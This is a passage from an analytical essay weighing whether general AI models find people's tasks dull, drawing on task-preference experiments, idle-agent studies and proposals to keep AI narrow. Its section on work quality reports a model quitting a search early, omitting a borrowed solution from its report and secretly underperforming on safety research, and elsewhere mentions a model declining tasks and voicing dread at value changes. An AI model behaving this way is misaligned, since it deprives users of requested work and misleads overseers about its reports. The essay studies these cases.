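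What people ask also changes as they gain experience and as new people join. Chatterji and colleagues grouped users by when they signed up and found that every group sent more messages over time. They attribute this to better models and to people gradually discovering new uses. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which used records from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, found less change in individuals and found that the overall trends came from differences between earlier and later users. Under either explanation, a list of requests from 2026 will be out of date in a few years.

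Google's study leaves out Google Maps and Google Translate, which over a billion people use. When somebody checks a route or a weather forecast in a specialised program, the query doesn't appear in a chatbot's records. These records therefore undercount both the difficult questions that people think are hopeless and the simple ones that narrow systems already answer well.

### One narrow system for each kind of request

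If narrow systems are to replace general ones, somebody has to build enough of them. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of request, and that the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. The share of requests that belong to the *k* most common kinds is then

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10,000)

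A company that builds one system per kind, starting with the most common, gets these results.

| Systems built | Requests covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30% |
| 100 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 76% |
| 6,100 | 95% |

The first 100 systems are probably worth building. The last few of the 6,100 would each handle about one request in 60,000, and even with all 6,100 built, one request in 20 would have no system to handle it.

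Real requests seem to be spread out in a similar way. Anthropic found over 3,000 different work tasks in conversations from November 2025, and the ten most common made up 24 per cent. By February the top ten's share had fallen to 19 per cent, so the most common requests were less dominant than in the illustration. Anthropic's March 2026 report links the wider spread partly to newer users, who ask more about sports, products and home maintenance. In Google's data, the average task received more than five times as many requests as the median one, compared with 4.9 times in the illustration.

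Three changes would make the job easier, but each of them brings back some generality.

Broader domains would reduce the number of systems needed. If each system covered 20 kinds of request, it would take 500 systems to cover everything and at least 307 to reach 95 per cent coverage. With 400 kinds each, 25 systems would cover everything. But a system that could answer 400 kinds of legal question would need much of the flexibility of a general one.

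Every system has to read a request and write a reply, so developers could build that part once and add a small specialised part for each kind of request. The shared part would then have to understand all 10,000 kinds, which is roughly what a general language model does.

A router is a program that sends each request to the right system. Users then don't have to search through thousands of systems, but somebody still has to build them all. Routers also make mistakes. If the systems covered 95 per cent of requests and the router chose correctly for 97 per cent of those, about 92 per cent of all requests would reach a suitable system.

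Routing saves much more work if a general system can take the requests that no narrow system handles. A company could then build only the 100 most useful narrow systems, send them 53 per cent of requests, and leave the rest to the general one. The NVIDIA researchers recommended something close to this for cutting costs. It's a good argument for adding narrow systems to a general one, but not for replacing it.

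### A letter about a medical bill

Many requests belong to more than one kind, especially when people deal with institutions, though the illustration assumes that each belongs to only one. Iscenko and colleagues compared Americans' requests outside work with how they spend their time. The share of requests about government services and civic duties was almost 20 times the share of time people spent on them. For professional and personal care services, which include legal and medical ones, it was more than seven times.

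Suppose the office worker goes to hospital with a sudden headache and a weak arm, and a doctor orders a brain scan to check for a stroke. The bill lists $900 for the consultation, $1,080 for the scan, and the same $180 blood test twice. Her insurer pays 80 per cent of the consultation and of one blood test, but refuses to cover the scan because it considers it unnecessary. The hospital asks her for the remaining $1,476. She uploads the papers and asks for help with a letter.

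- **Arithmetic:** Without the duplicate blood test she owes $1,296. If the insurer also paid 80 per cent of the scan, she would owe $432.
- **Medicine:** The claim form mentions only a headache. The system has to know that a weak arm can be a sign of a stroke, which makes the scan reasonable.
- **Law:** Her policy covers necessary scans and gives her 180 days to appeal. The appeal must go to the insurer, while the duplicate charge is the hospital's mistake, so she needs two letters.
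- **Tact:** She needs a supporting note from the doctor, so the letter to the hospital shouldn't accuse anyone of fraud over what was probably a slip.

These parts depend on one another. The weak arm determines whether the legal argument works, which in turn determines whether she owes $1,296 or $432. Four separate systems would have to pass this information to each other, and something would have to detect that a request for "a letter" needed all four. If each system was right 95 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the whole job would be right only about 81 per cent of the time. Building a dedicated system for every combination of fields isn't practical either, because there are 12,650 ways to choose four fields out of 25.

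Workers also use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation, and some of these tasks become a regular part of their work, according to OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026). People working outside their own field are less likely than a specialist to know which narrow system to ask for.

A company could still sell a program that only writes letters about medical bills. Its purpose would be narrow, but the task would require a good deal of knowledge about medicine, law and arithmetic, and about how to ask a doctor for a favour. Drexler made the same point about translation. Ansari, an assistant for questions about Islam, is a real example, and had handled more than 140,000 conversations by March 2026. General assistants such as Claude can call it as a tool, which is an example of routing. But *Ansari* (2026) reports that imams and teachers also use it to draft sermons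 and lessons, and writing a sermon about debt or divorce requires some understanding of the subject.

This complicates the case for narrow systems. If broad knowledge were enough to make a mind find bills dull, the program that writes letters about them would find them dull too, just as Claude would.

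## 2025–2026: Which tasks general models choose when they can choose

A model's choices between requests give some evidence of which ones it finds dull. In April 2026, Anthropic published a large test of such choices in the system card (a safety and capability report) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to this general model because it is skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws.

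### A tournament of 3,600 tasks

The test worked as follows.

1. A language model wrote the tasks, and a filter removed the unrealistic ones. Of the 3,600 that remained, 3,170 followed common kinds of real request to Claude, such as coding, analysis and writing. The other 430 covered unusual cases, including harmful requests and tasks that let the model pick its own topic.
2. Mythos Preview saw two tasks at a time, with a note that the choice was entirely up to it, and had to complete the one it preferred.
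3. This went on for 50 rounds in the Swiss format used at chess tournaments, which pairs entrants that have done about equally well so far.
4. The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the scale that chess players use.
5. Another model scored every task on seven properties, including difficulty, helpfulness and harmlessness, so that the researchers could see which properties went with a high rating.

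In the standard version of Elo, the chance that task A beats task B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

A task that leads another by 100 points wins 64 per cent of the time, and one that leads by 400 wins 91 per cent. The method saves a great deal of work because 50 rounds of 1,800 pairs cover at most 1.4 per cent of the about 6.5 million possible pairs of tasks.

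But Elo has no zero point. Adding 500 to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a low rating means only that the model usually picked something else. It doesn't show that the model dislikes the task.

### What Mythos Preview preferred

Mythos Preview's ratings of tasks rose with difficulty more strongly than those of any earlier model in the comparison. Difficulty ran from 0, for looking up a fact, to 10, for research. Hard tasks also tended to be new and complex. Anthropic interprets the result as a preference for substantial tasks over trivial ones, and writes in the system card that the model "disprefers simple, well-scoped tasks".

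Follow-up tests suggested that a task's complexity mattered more than its subject. The model rated inventing a system of music, mathematics or ecology as highly as inventing a language. When the researchers reduced the language task to a vocabulary list, it lost much of its appeal. The model also preferred designing an art installation about an animal's senses to designing a cheap water filter, although its reasoning described the filter as more useful.

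The researchers also asked the model to pick the more helpful task in each pair instead of the one it preferred. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.48, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. If both sets of ratings were bell-shaped, the model would prefer the task it called more helpful in about two pairs out of three. Other rewordings, such as asking which task was most enjoyable, gave correlations between 0.73 and 0.89 with the original ranking. This is good evidence for part of step 2, since what the model chooses partly differs from what it considers useful to people.

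The tasks models prefer still overlap a good deal with the tasks people need help with. Judged helpfulness and harmlessness were among the strongest predictors of preference, alongside difficulty. The top-rated tasks included helping a worried owner understand an 11-year-old dog's abnormal blood test before phoning the vet, and helping a small business owner who had missed a loan deadline by three days because of a hospital stay. Neither task would be difficult for a model that can exploit flaws in operating systems.

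The bottom of the ranking fits step 2 even less well. Requests to help cause harm dominated the bottom 20, but if errands bored the model more than anything else, receipts and vocabulary lists should have come last. One of the harmful requests, from a car dealer's employee who wanted to wreck a customer's car without leaving a trace, was also a fairly challenging problem.

Anthropic also used probes, which estimate how strongly a model's internal activity represents a given concept. Just before Mythos Preview began a task, its representation of "indifferent" tended to be stronger for tasks it ranked low. When it ranked tasks by helpfulness, "bored" had the strongest link with a low rank. The probes also respond to the emotions of anyone in the text, such as a frightened pet owner asking for help, so these results may not reflect the model's own reaction to the task.

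### When the user doesn't care

Eleos AI Research, an outside group that studies whether AI systems might have welfare, interviewed two unfinished versions of Mythos Preview and ran automated tests on them. According to its summary in Anthropic's card, the model's stated task preferences were largely consistent. Among harmless tasks, though, these only weakly predicted its choices. It tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks, but it didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones.

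This is hard to reconcile with the tournament, where the model tended to choose difficult tasks. The two groups tested different versions of the model, and the harmful tasks could explain some of the tournament's pattern. The tournament may also have been closer to a survey than it looks, because the rankings were similar when the model didn't have to do the task it picked. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) combines verbal and behavioural tests for a similar reason, drawing on research into the welfare of people and animals.

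Eleos also got around Elo's missing zero point by telling the model that the user didn't mind whether it did a task. In interviews, one version had complained of "corporate positivity-speak", such as writing that presents redundancies as good news. The model wrote such things without protest when instructed to, but declined many of them when told that the user didn't mind. According to the summary, this was not true of other mundane tasks.

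The model didn't drop tasks just because they were dull, even when it had permission to, and that matters more for the argument than any of the Elo ratings. It avoided tasks that called for writing it had elsewhere described as hollow or manipulative. A company that uses AI to write cheerful memos may therefore have some reason to worry about reluctance, but an office worker with a pile of receipts to process has much less.

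### Whether the pattern lasted

In June 2026 Anthropic added a test that changes one property of a task while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For instance, a request to fix a spreadsheet might involve one broken formula in the easy version and forty linked workbooks in the hard one. The researchers compare each version with the same set of other tasks and record how often the model picks that version.

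Every model's preference for tasks rose with difficulty at first, then fell for the hardest ones. The models differed in whether they chose the easiest or the hardest tasks more often.

| Model | Preference between hard and easy versions | Among the top-rated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | Easiest over hardest | Urgent debugging, rigorous mathematics |
| **Claude Mythos 5** (June 2026) | Hardest over easiest | Stories, invented languages, urgent technical problems |
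| **Claude Opus 5** (July 2026) | No clear preference | Mathematics and stories with tight constraints |
| **Claude Mythos 5.1** (September 2026) | Slightly towards harder | Questions about AI, urgent mathematics and personal help |

In April, Anthropic noted that the link between preference and difficulty seemed to grow as models became more capable. That trend didn't continue. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 matches Mythos 5 on many tests of ability, but Opus 5 doesn't share its preference for hard tasks. Mythos 5.1 outperforms Mythos 5 on most tests, yet Anthropic found that its preference for difficulty was a little weaker. If the trend had continued, it would have been a serious point in favour of step 2, because models would have found errands less attractive as they became more capable.

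A preference for inventive tasks lasted better. The more a task called for new ideas instead of existing information, the more often Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 all chose it, with no sign of a limit. Many everyday requests are for known facts or for edits to a finished text, so this preference gives step 2 some support. Opus 5 also favored puzzles with strict rules, such as writing a history of physics in which Newton never published the *Principia*.

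However, urgency can make an ordinary task attractive. One of Mythos 5's top-rated requests came from a developer who had a client demonstration the next morning and whose drop-down menu kept opening behind another part of the page. The favourites of Claude Sonnet 5, a model from about the same time, included practical everyday "rescue" tasks. These models might rate the office worker's spreadsheet task fairly highly if the board were meeting in an hour.

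A smaller experiment suggests that such leanings aren't limited to Anthropic's models. *Do LLMs have stable preferences* offered OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 pairs drawn from twelve tasks. The two models' ratings showed that they leaned towards or away from the same tasks, though sometimes by very different amounts.

### Models with nothing to do

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025), a computer scientist at TU Wien, gave models no task instead of a choice between two. He ran six models three times each with the instruction "You have no external task and can do what you want". Each run lasted ten cycles, and the note a model wrote at the end of one cycle became its input for the next. The model could also save memories and send messages to a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply.

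Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

| Model | Carried out a project | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **o3** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Grok 4** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Claude Opus 4.1** | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **7** | **4** | **7** |

In one project, OpenAI's o3 used its own knowledge to review how ants find food by following scent trails. Programmers already use a version of this method to search for short routes. The model proposed adding a repellent scent to mark bad routes, worked out some of the mathematics, and wrote a program to test the idea. It could not run the program, so it traced through the code by reasoning and found four bugs.

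In one of the Gemini runs, the model tested whether it could predict its own behaviour. It predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator about predictability, but it began by rereading its notes about itself. It concluded that it could not foresee its exact actions and decided to predict broad categories of action from then on.

Szeider cautions that the patterns probably reflect training data and model design rather than self-awareness. People have written many stories, including Lem's, in which a machine with time to itself wonders what it is. The instructions may also have contributed. They described the model as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so a model that spent its ten cycles checking sums would not have been following them.

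None of the runs that Szeider describes in detail dealt with a subject very remote from human thought. People have written extensively about ant trails, emergence and the nature of the self. We can learn something from this about which subjects the models chose when nobody gave them a direction, but not about the limits of what they could think about.

### Two copies of the same model

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that two copies of the model left to converse tended towards a "spiritual bliss attractor state", meaning a state that conversations keep ending up in wherever they start. A year later, Anthropic had several models talk to themselves in 200 conversations each. Each conversation ran for 30 turns and opened with a message saying that the models could act freely.

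The older models still behaved this way. Consciousness was the main topic in 72 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, and 32 per cent of Opus 4.1's ended in strings of infinity signs, celebratory emoji and affirmations in capital letters. No model from the 4.5 generation onwards did this. Mythos Preview talked most often about its uncertainty over its own experience, and 55 per cent of its conversations ended with the two copies discussing, coherently but in circles, why they could not end the conversation.

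Some pairs of models began by inventing a small task, and one pair wrote a sonnet, but the structure usually faded within a few turns. Anthropic describes a lack of direction in all the models when they have no outside objective. A mind with much better things to think about than people's tasks should have done more with this freedom. The set-up partly explains the result, since two strangers told to chat freely seldom take up serious work, and o3 did more when it had a memory and worked alone. Still, these models kept talking because they had nothing else to pursue, unlike Golem, which fell silent to pursue something else.

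### A taste for novelty is not curiosity

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that present-day agents don't explore out of curiosity at all. Schmidhuber, whose theory of compression progress rewards a learner for improving its predictions, is one of the co-authors. They would call an agent curious only if it meets these conditions:

- It predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions.
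- What it observes improves those predictions while it works.
- It chooses actions partly because it expects to learn from them.
- It keeps the improvement after the original observations have left its working memory.

An agent that investigates freely must also decide for itself what is worth predicting.

Their example is an agent that studies a new material. An agent that merely samples will list varied hypotheses, test them in any order and add the failures to its notes. A curious agent works out which experiment would best distinguish between the rival hypotheses, runs it, revises its beliefs and uses them to choose the next experiment. Language models merely sample by default, because their weights stay fixed while they work.

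Szeider's agents fall short of this standard. Gemini made a prediction and learned from its failure, but the prediction was about its own behaviour, and the definition requires predictions about the surroundings. The o3 agent had a good question about its repellent scent but no way to observe the answer.

Amayuelas and colleagues leave open whether a model might do some of this learning internally as it reads, so curiosity may be present but undemonstrated. Mythos Preview's choices in the tournament are still weaker evidence of curiosity than they may appear. It preferred new and complex tasks, and its preference fell off for tasks that were too easy or too hard, as a curious machine's would. But a model could have acquired these habits in training without learning anything from the tasks it picks. Such a model would not build up discoveries that could draw it away from people's work.

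### Does a model work worse on tasks it ranks low?

Step 3 needs more than a preference, and the evidence that models refuse dull tasks or do them badly consists mostly of isolated cases.

In one comparison, a newer and more capable model tolerated a dull task better than an older one. In informal tests, someone repeatedly sent Claude Sonnet 3.5 the word "hi". Its replies became irritated, and it warned that it would stop responding, then did. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview, given the same messages, usually sent about seven confused replies and then began a serial story that ran for dozens of turns, while continuing to invite the user to say something else. One story featured eleven animals and a villain called Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter.

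Anthropic found signs of negative emotion in 1.7 per cent of ordinary conversations with its earlier models. Of these, 97 per cent involved a failed task and a user who criticised the model for it. The other main causes were abuse, attempts to get round the model's safeguards, and distressed users who rejected help. Anthropic did not list tedious requests among the main causes. Signs of positive emotion were much more common and usually followed a task the model had completed successfully.

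Models can also be remarkably persistent at tedious work, even when it would be better to stop. When Mythos Preview had to answer a simple question with a tool that returned nothing, it tried 847 times, with increasingly strange workarounds, before apologising.

The worrying cases come from Mythos 5's internal activity. Anthropic used a program to translate that activity into short descriptions for transcripts that other monitoring had flagged.

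- In a very long session spent speeding up a piece of code, the descriptions mentioned tiredness and a growing risk of errors just before the model decided to stop. Its written output didn't mention either.
- When a user asked for an exhaustive search of a collection of papers, the model ran one search, declared that there was nothing relevant and finished. The descriptions suggested that it thought it was running out of text allowance, when it had 2.43 million tokens left.
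- A probe for boredom picked out a coding job in which the model had used a finished solution that it found in the project's history, then delivered a clean report that left this out.

An office worker would probably not notice careless work like the search, though the carelessness seems to have come from a mistaken belief about resources. The coding job comes closest to step 3, but it is a single transcript, the probe's signal doesn't establish that boredom caused the shortcut, and the translating program's output is sometimes made up.

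OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done weaker work on some safety research without saying so. OpenAI associated this with the model's ethical doubts, not with boredom, but the case still makes step 3 more credible as a mechanism, because it shows that a model's attitude to a task can go together with worse work that the model doesn't disclose.

To measure the effect of dullness properly, a researcher would have to compare tasks of equal difficulty. Models often rank hard tasks higher and also make more mistakes on them, so a simple comparison could make it seem that models do worse at what they like. Suppose a model makes mistakes in 4 per cent of the tasks it likes and 6 per cent of equally hard ones that it doesn't. The researcher would need about 1,900 tasks of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance.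 A developer with millions of records could do this in an afternoon, but an office worker who gave the model ten tasks a week would need more than seven years to collect enough tasks to tell.

### How much of this is training?

Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful and avoid harm, so those properties unsurprisingly predict which tasks Claude chooses. Its preferences for difficulty and invention are more interesting because they are further from anything Anthropic deliberately trains, as the company says of invention in particular. They must still come from training. A model rewarded for solving hard problems might well come to choose them, much as people often enjoy what they have been praised for.

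Training may also affect a model's statements about itself. *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare*, a critical review on LessWrong, argues that Claude Opus 4.7 answers questions about its welfare as if it had been trained in how to answer them. Anthropic reports that 93.9 per cent of Mythos 5.1's interview responses mentioned that its answers might be positive only because of its training. The company doesn't regard this as a sign of special insight, since the training data may contain discussions of the same worry. A model can learn both choices and answers about feelings from the same text, though choices are somewhat harder to rehearse.

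One way to address this is to test a model before post-training turns it into an assistant. Anthropic interviewed such a version of Mythos 5 about its circumstances. Some responses were in the first person, and one expressed dread at the thought of having its values changed. Others drifted into the style of a document, occasionally on an unrelated subject. It's unclear whether this version had a consistent character whose preferences could be measured.

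These tests provide a good deal of evidence about particular products but very little about general intelligence itself. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 are both general systems from the same company, yet one tends to choose the easiest version of a task and the other the hardest. If generality itself made people's questions dull, both models should have leaned the same way. The difference is good news for buyers of AI systems, because it means developers can measure which tasks a model tends to choose before they sell it, and may be able to change that tendency.

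## 2024–2026: Proposals to keep AI systems narrow

Several researchers want to limit AI systems because they fear that people will misuse very capable ones or lose control of them. These risks could give a company good reason not to use a general system for payroll, even if the system does the work willingly and isn't bored by it. A system whose only goal is to process receipts could still be dangerous if, like Bostrom's paperclip maker, it took that goal too far. Safety could therefore justify step 5 of the argument, that narrow systems are what people need, even if steps 2 and 3 are false. But several of the proposals limit something other than the number of domains a system covers.

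### Giving up one of three properties

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute published *Keep the Future Human* in March 2025. He thinks the worst risks come from systems that combine strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong generality, in his terms, if it can do tasks that nobody trained it for and has a significant ability to learn new ones. His proposed rules get stricter as a system combines more of these properties. They rely on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptably low.

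| Type of system | Example | What the developer would need |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong in none** | A spam filter | Nothing |
| **Strong in one** | AlphaFold | Possibly a safety case before release |
| **Strong in two** | MuZero, which teaches itself different games | Registration before training, then an approved safety case and independent audits |
| **Strong in all three** | AGI | Official approval before training, then a safety case that guarantees limited risk |
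| **Above a set amount of computing** | Superintelligence | Nothing would suffice until countries agreed to raise the limit |

Aguirre would also make developers liable for any harm from systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, even if nobody had been careless. Developers could avoid this stricter liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive, so they could choose which of the three properties to limit. He would cap computing at 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations per second in use. If a company trained a small model on a large one's answers, he would also count the computing used to train the large model.

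*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities discussed by more than 100 conference participants, reproduces Aguirre's diagram of the three properties and, for each property, proposes research on systems that lack it. The project's website, Keep the Future Human, now promotes his later essay, *Control Inversion*. His limits remain a proposal. Companies now sell general systems that work as agents and match experts at many tasks, the combination he most wanted to regulate.

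### Knowledge without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that could cover every subject but would have no goals. The proposal restricts the system's actions by limiting its output to the probability that an answer is correct.

The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories to explain the data and gives more weight to theories that are short and fit well. An inference machine uses the weighted theories to estimate how likely an answer is. Suppose an expense column is £23.40 too high. Somebody may have entered a taxi receipt twice, or a currency error and a rounding error may add up to the same amount. Both theories explain the total, but if the second takes 10 more bits to describe, it gets 1/1,024 of the first's weight. If these were the only theories, the system would put the probability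 of a duplicate receipt at about 99.9 per cent. Its training would not reward it for pleasing the office worker.

Scientist AI would estimate only what is true, whereas Karnofsky's tool searched for the best action. Bengio and colleagues would ask Scientist AI about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence, to avoid the self-fulfilling predictions that worried Yudkowsky.

Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. If an agent proposed a bank transfer, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and software would block the transfer if that chance exceeded a limit people had set. So the plan could make general agents safer instead of replacing them. They would first adapt an existing leading model and later train a new one from scratch, to avoid the goals that reinforcement learning and imitating people can produce. In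 June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

A user could still turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and carrying out the answer, much as in Tallinn's main loop. Bengio and colleagues suggest that another copy of the system could screen such questions, but add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

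### Microsoft's medical example

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a new research team in November 2025. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he proposes systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and have limited autonomy (Suleyman, 2025). He expects specialised systems to be easier to contain, but offers no test of this.

His main example is medicine. Microsoft's MAI-DxO solved 85 per cent of a set of difficult published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He says that doctors solve about 20 per cent at best and order many more expensive tests. Although MAI-DxO was built for medicine, it works by coordinating language models, and it got its best results with OpenAI's o3, a general model that can answer questions on almost any subject.

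Suleyman also wants to give everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, work and organise their lives. Such a companion would have to be general. He rejects talk of a race to AGI, but Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) interpreted the launch as an attempt to catch up in that race. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that the team would put human control ahead of maximum capability.

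In September 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also said that superintelligence must remain under human control (Compton, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*). A few days later, Suleyman warned that Anthropic's way of training Claude could make AI impossible to control, according to *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026). A company could share both concerns and still build a general system.

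### Specialists trained from a network of facts

Niraj Jha's group at Princeton proposes "domain-specific superintelligence" mainly to save energy and improve reasoning, not to prevent a loss of control. The group restricts each model's domain but sets no particular limit on its actions. In *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025) built a medical model.

1. A program follows a path through a knowledge graph, which is a network of facts. One path runs from diabetes to kidney disease, which diabetes makes more likely, and on to anaemia, which kidney disease can cause.
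2. A general language model turns the path into a multiple-choice question about a patient.
3. Another model writes out the reasoning, and two more check it.
4. The researchers train QwQ-32B, a general model with 32 billion weights, on 24,000 of these questions.

The resulting model, QwQ-Med-3, beat leading general models in all 15 categories of a medical test. The researchers had built the test from the same graph used to train the model, which gave it an advantage. QwQ-Med-3 also beat the original QwQ on outside medical tests, which is stronger evidence that the training helped. A follow-up, *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026), uses the paths to reward correct reasoning and describes the work as an early step.

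Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) want to keep general abilities. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, they propose "societies" of small specialist models, with a general-purpose model that divides each request among them. They expect that adding specialists could "asymptotically approach the breadth of AGI". Like Drexler's services, the collection would be general even though most of its parts were narrow.

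### A model that only knows about shafts

Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, take restriction of domain much further. They borrow the word "monotropic" from a theory of autism, in which some people concentrate their attention on a few interests. A monotropic model has four properties:

- Its developers deliberately train it mostly or entirely on one domain.
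- They aim for the best performance there and accept poor performance elsewhere.
- Its training data come from validated physical, mathematical or logical models.
- It behaves predictably within its domain and is plainly incompetent outside it.

Their demonstration model, Mini-Enedina, calculates how the shafts that transmit power in machines bend and wear out. It has 37.5 million weights; QwQ-Med-3 has more than 800 times as many. The team trained it on 60,000 problems that conventional software had solved, then tested it on 6,000 more. All its answers passed automatic checks of their structure and numbers, but on 15 per cent of the hardest problems it failed to end its answer correctly.

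The model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, was 1.08. A perfect score is 1, and 1.08 means the model typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 93 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that this score overstates the model's ability, because much of the text is standard code and formatting, which is easy to predict.

When the researchers asked Mini-Enedina about history or literature, it produced repetitive nonsense. A user would notice this, but the researchers wanted a clear refusal. They didn't compare the model with a general one trained on the same problems, or ask engineers to judge its work. The experiment shows that a very narrow language model is possible, but not that it works better than a general one.

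Their safety argument uses a formula for the harm that a system can be expected to do per question:

expected harm = Σ *P*(*d*) × *ε*(*d*) × *H*(*d*)

The sum covers every domain *d*, where *P* is the chance that a question belongs to that domain, *ε* is the error rate there, and *H* is the harm from an error. For example, an engineering firm might find that 90 per cent of its questions concern shafts and 10 per cent concern flat plates, with every error costing £10,000. A narrow model that gets 0.1 per cent of shaft questions wrong and refuses the others would do £9 of harm per question on average, compared with £100 for a general model that gets 1 per cent of all questions wrong.

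But the formula treats a refusal as harmless, so a system that refused every question would get a perfect score. If each refused question cost the firm more than £910 in delays, the general model would be the better choice.

### A rule for the police

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, propose that police forces should prefer a narrow tool wherever one can do the job and they have the data, methods and expertise to build it. To build such a tool, developers must decide what counts as a correct answer. They can then measure how often the tool is wrong and whether it makes more mistakes about some ethnic groups than others.

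A general model's summary of a witness statement is much harder to check. Every sentence might be true while the summary leaves out the most important detail. An officer can detect the omission only by reading the whole statement, which takes the time the summary was supposed to save.

Relins and Birks admit that in many cases no narrow tool will be viable, because the task is too new, the training data don't exist or development would cost too much. They want police forces to record the reason in each case. They also recommend pausing the operational use of general models until researchers have evidence on how they perform particular tasks. For now, following their advice would often mean leaving the work to people.

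Under their rule, a report-writing program counts as general if it runs on a general model, and so does a longer process in which such a model performs only one step. MAI-DxO would therefore count as general. A payroll program written by Claude presumably would not, because Claude takes no part in calculating the wages.

### Checking that a system is narrow

Testers could check whether a system is narrow by giving it tasks outside its domain, such as asking a payroll model to translate a poem, write code or plan a chemistry experiment. They would need to remove any filter that blocks unrelated requests, because a filter could make even a general model like Claude appear narrow. They should also try neighbouring tasks, such as questions about pensions. Leitão Filho and colleagues acknowledge that the borders between domains can be unclear, as between beam analysis and general structural mechanics.

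A model that fails these tasks is not necessarily narrow, because it might learn them very quickly. *The Singapore Consensus* reports that a few dozen steps of extra training can often undo safeguards meant to resist tampering. Testers should therefore also train the model on a new task and measure how fast it improves. The table uses invented figures for three models of the same size learning to write tax letters.

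| Training examples | Payroll model built from scratch | Payroll model cut down from a general one | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0% acceptable | 0% acceptable | 0% acceptable |
| **100** | 2% | 85% | 1% |
| **10,000** | 40% | 95% | 38% |

Before training, all three models fail equally. After 100 examples, the model cut down from a general one does far better than the others, which suggests that it kept much of its general knowledge. Testers should also put worked examples in the model's instructions, because many language models can learn a task that way.

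These tests cover only the tasks that testers think to try. Restricting a system's output can give firmer assurance that it is narrow, as with a payroll program that can output only amounts of money. Regulators would also need to agree on a pass mark for the tests. Aguirre defines a narrow system as one with a fixed and quite limited set of tasks, but leaves the detailed standards to companies, charities and government agencies.

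### Rivals, dangerous specialists and combinations

A company that keeps its systems narrow may lose business to one that doesn't. Suleyman admits that less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely, and he calls for companies and governments to coordinate. Aguirre's plan is more specific. It relies on the small number of companies that make advanced chips and on the one firm, ASML, that makes the machines that etch them. Under it, governments could require chips that stop working unless a regulator regularly renews their permission to run. He thinks China and the United States would first have to decide, each for its own reasons, not to build superintelligence.

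More efficient software would weaken this plan. Aguirre cites a study that found the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, regulators would have to lower the limit tenfold every two and a half years to block equally capable systems. He accepts that the limit may have to fall or be replaced by rules about capabilities. His plan could still delay the most powerful systems, which is useful if researchers spend the time learning to control them.

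Another objection is that a narrow system can be dangerous within its own domain. A system expert only in virology might still help somebody design a virus. Aguirre agrees, and would regulate such a system more strictly even if it were narrow and passive. Narrowness makes a system less likely to escape control but does little to stop a malicious user, so dangerous narrow systems would also need limits on who can use them.

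Narrow systems might also combine into a general one. *From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, 2026) lists large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence, and Bengio and colleagues warn that narrow agents might collude. Aguirre still recommends combining specialised components, provided that people can understand and monitor how they work together. This oversight is realistic for a monthly payroll with one approval, but much less so for specialists that exchange thousands of messages a minute. If nobody checks those messages, testers should assess the specialists together as a single system.

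### The cost of waiting

Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI, and calls this "a real cost". He replies that people can build AGI once they know how to do it safely, and that almost everyone will still benefit, but the people who die in the meantime will not.

The number of deaths caused by delaying more powerful systems depends on what those systems could do. If they would prevent a million deaths a year, a five-year delay would lead to five million deaths. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the delay would still save more lives on average if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. If the systems would prevent 30 million deaths a year and the delay lasted ten years, the reduction would have to exceed 3.75 percentage points.

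Nobody can measure how much a delay would reduce the risk. Bengio and colleagues cite surveys in which many AI researchers put the probability of catastrophic outcomes from superintelligence above 10 per cent. On those estimates, even the longer delay could be worthwhile, but only if people used it to remove a large part of the danger.

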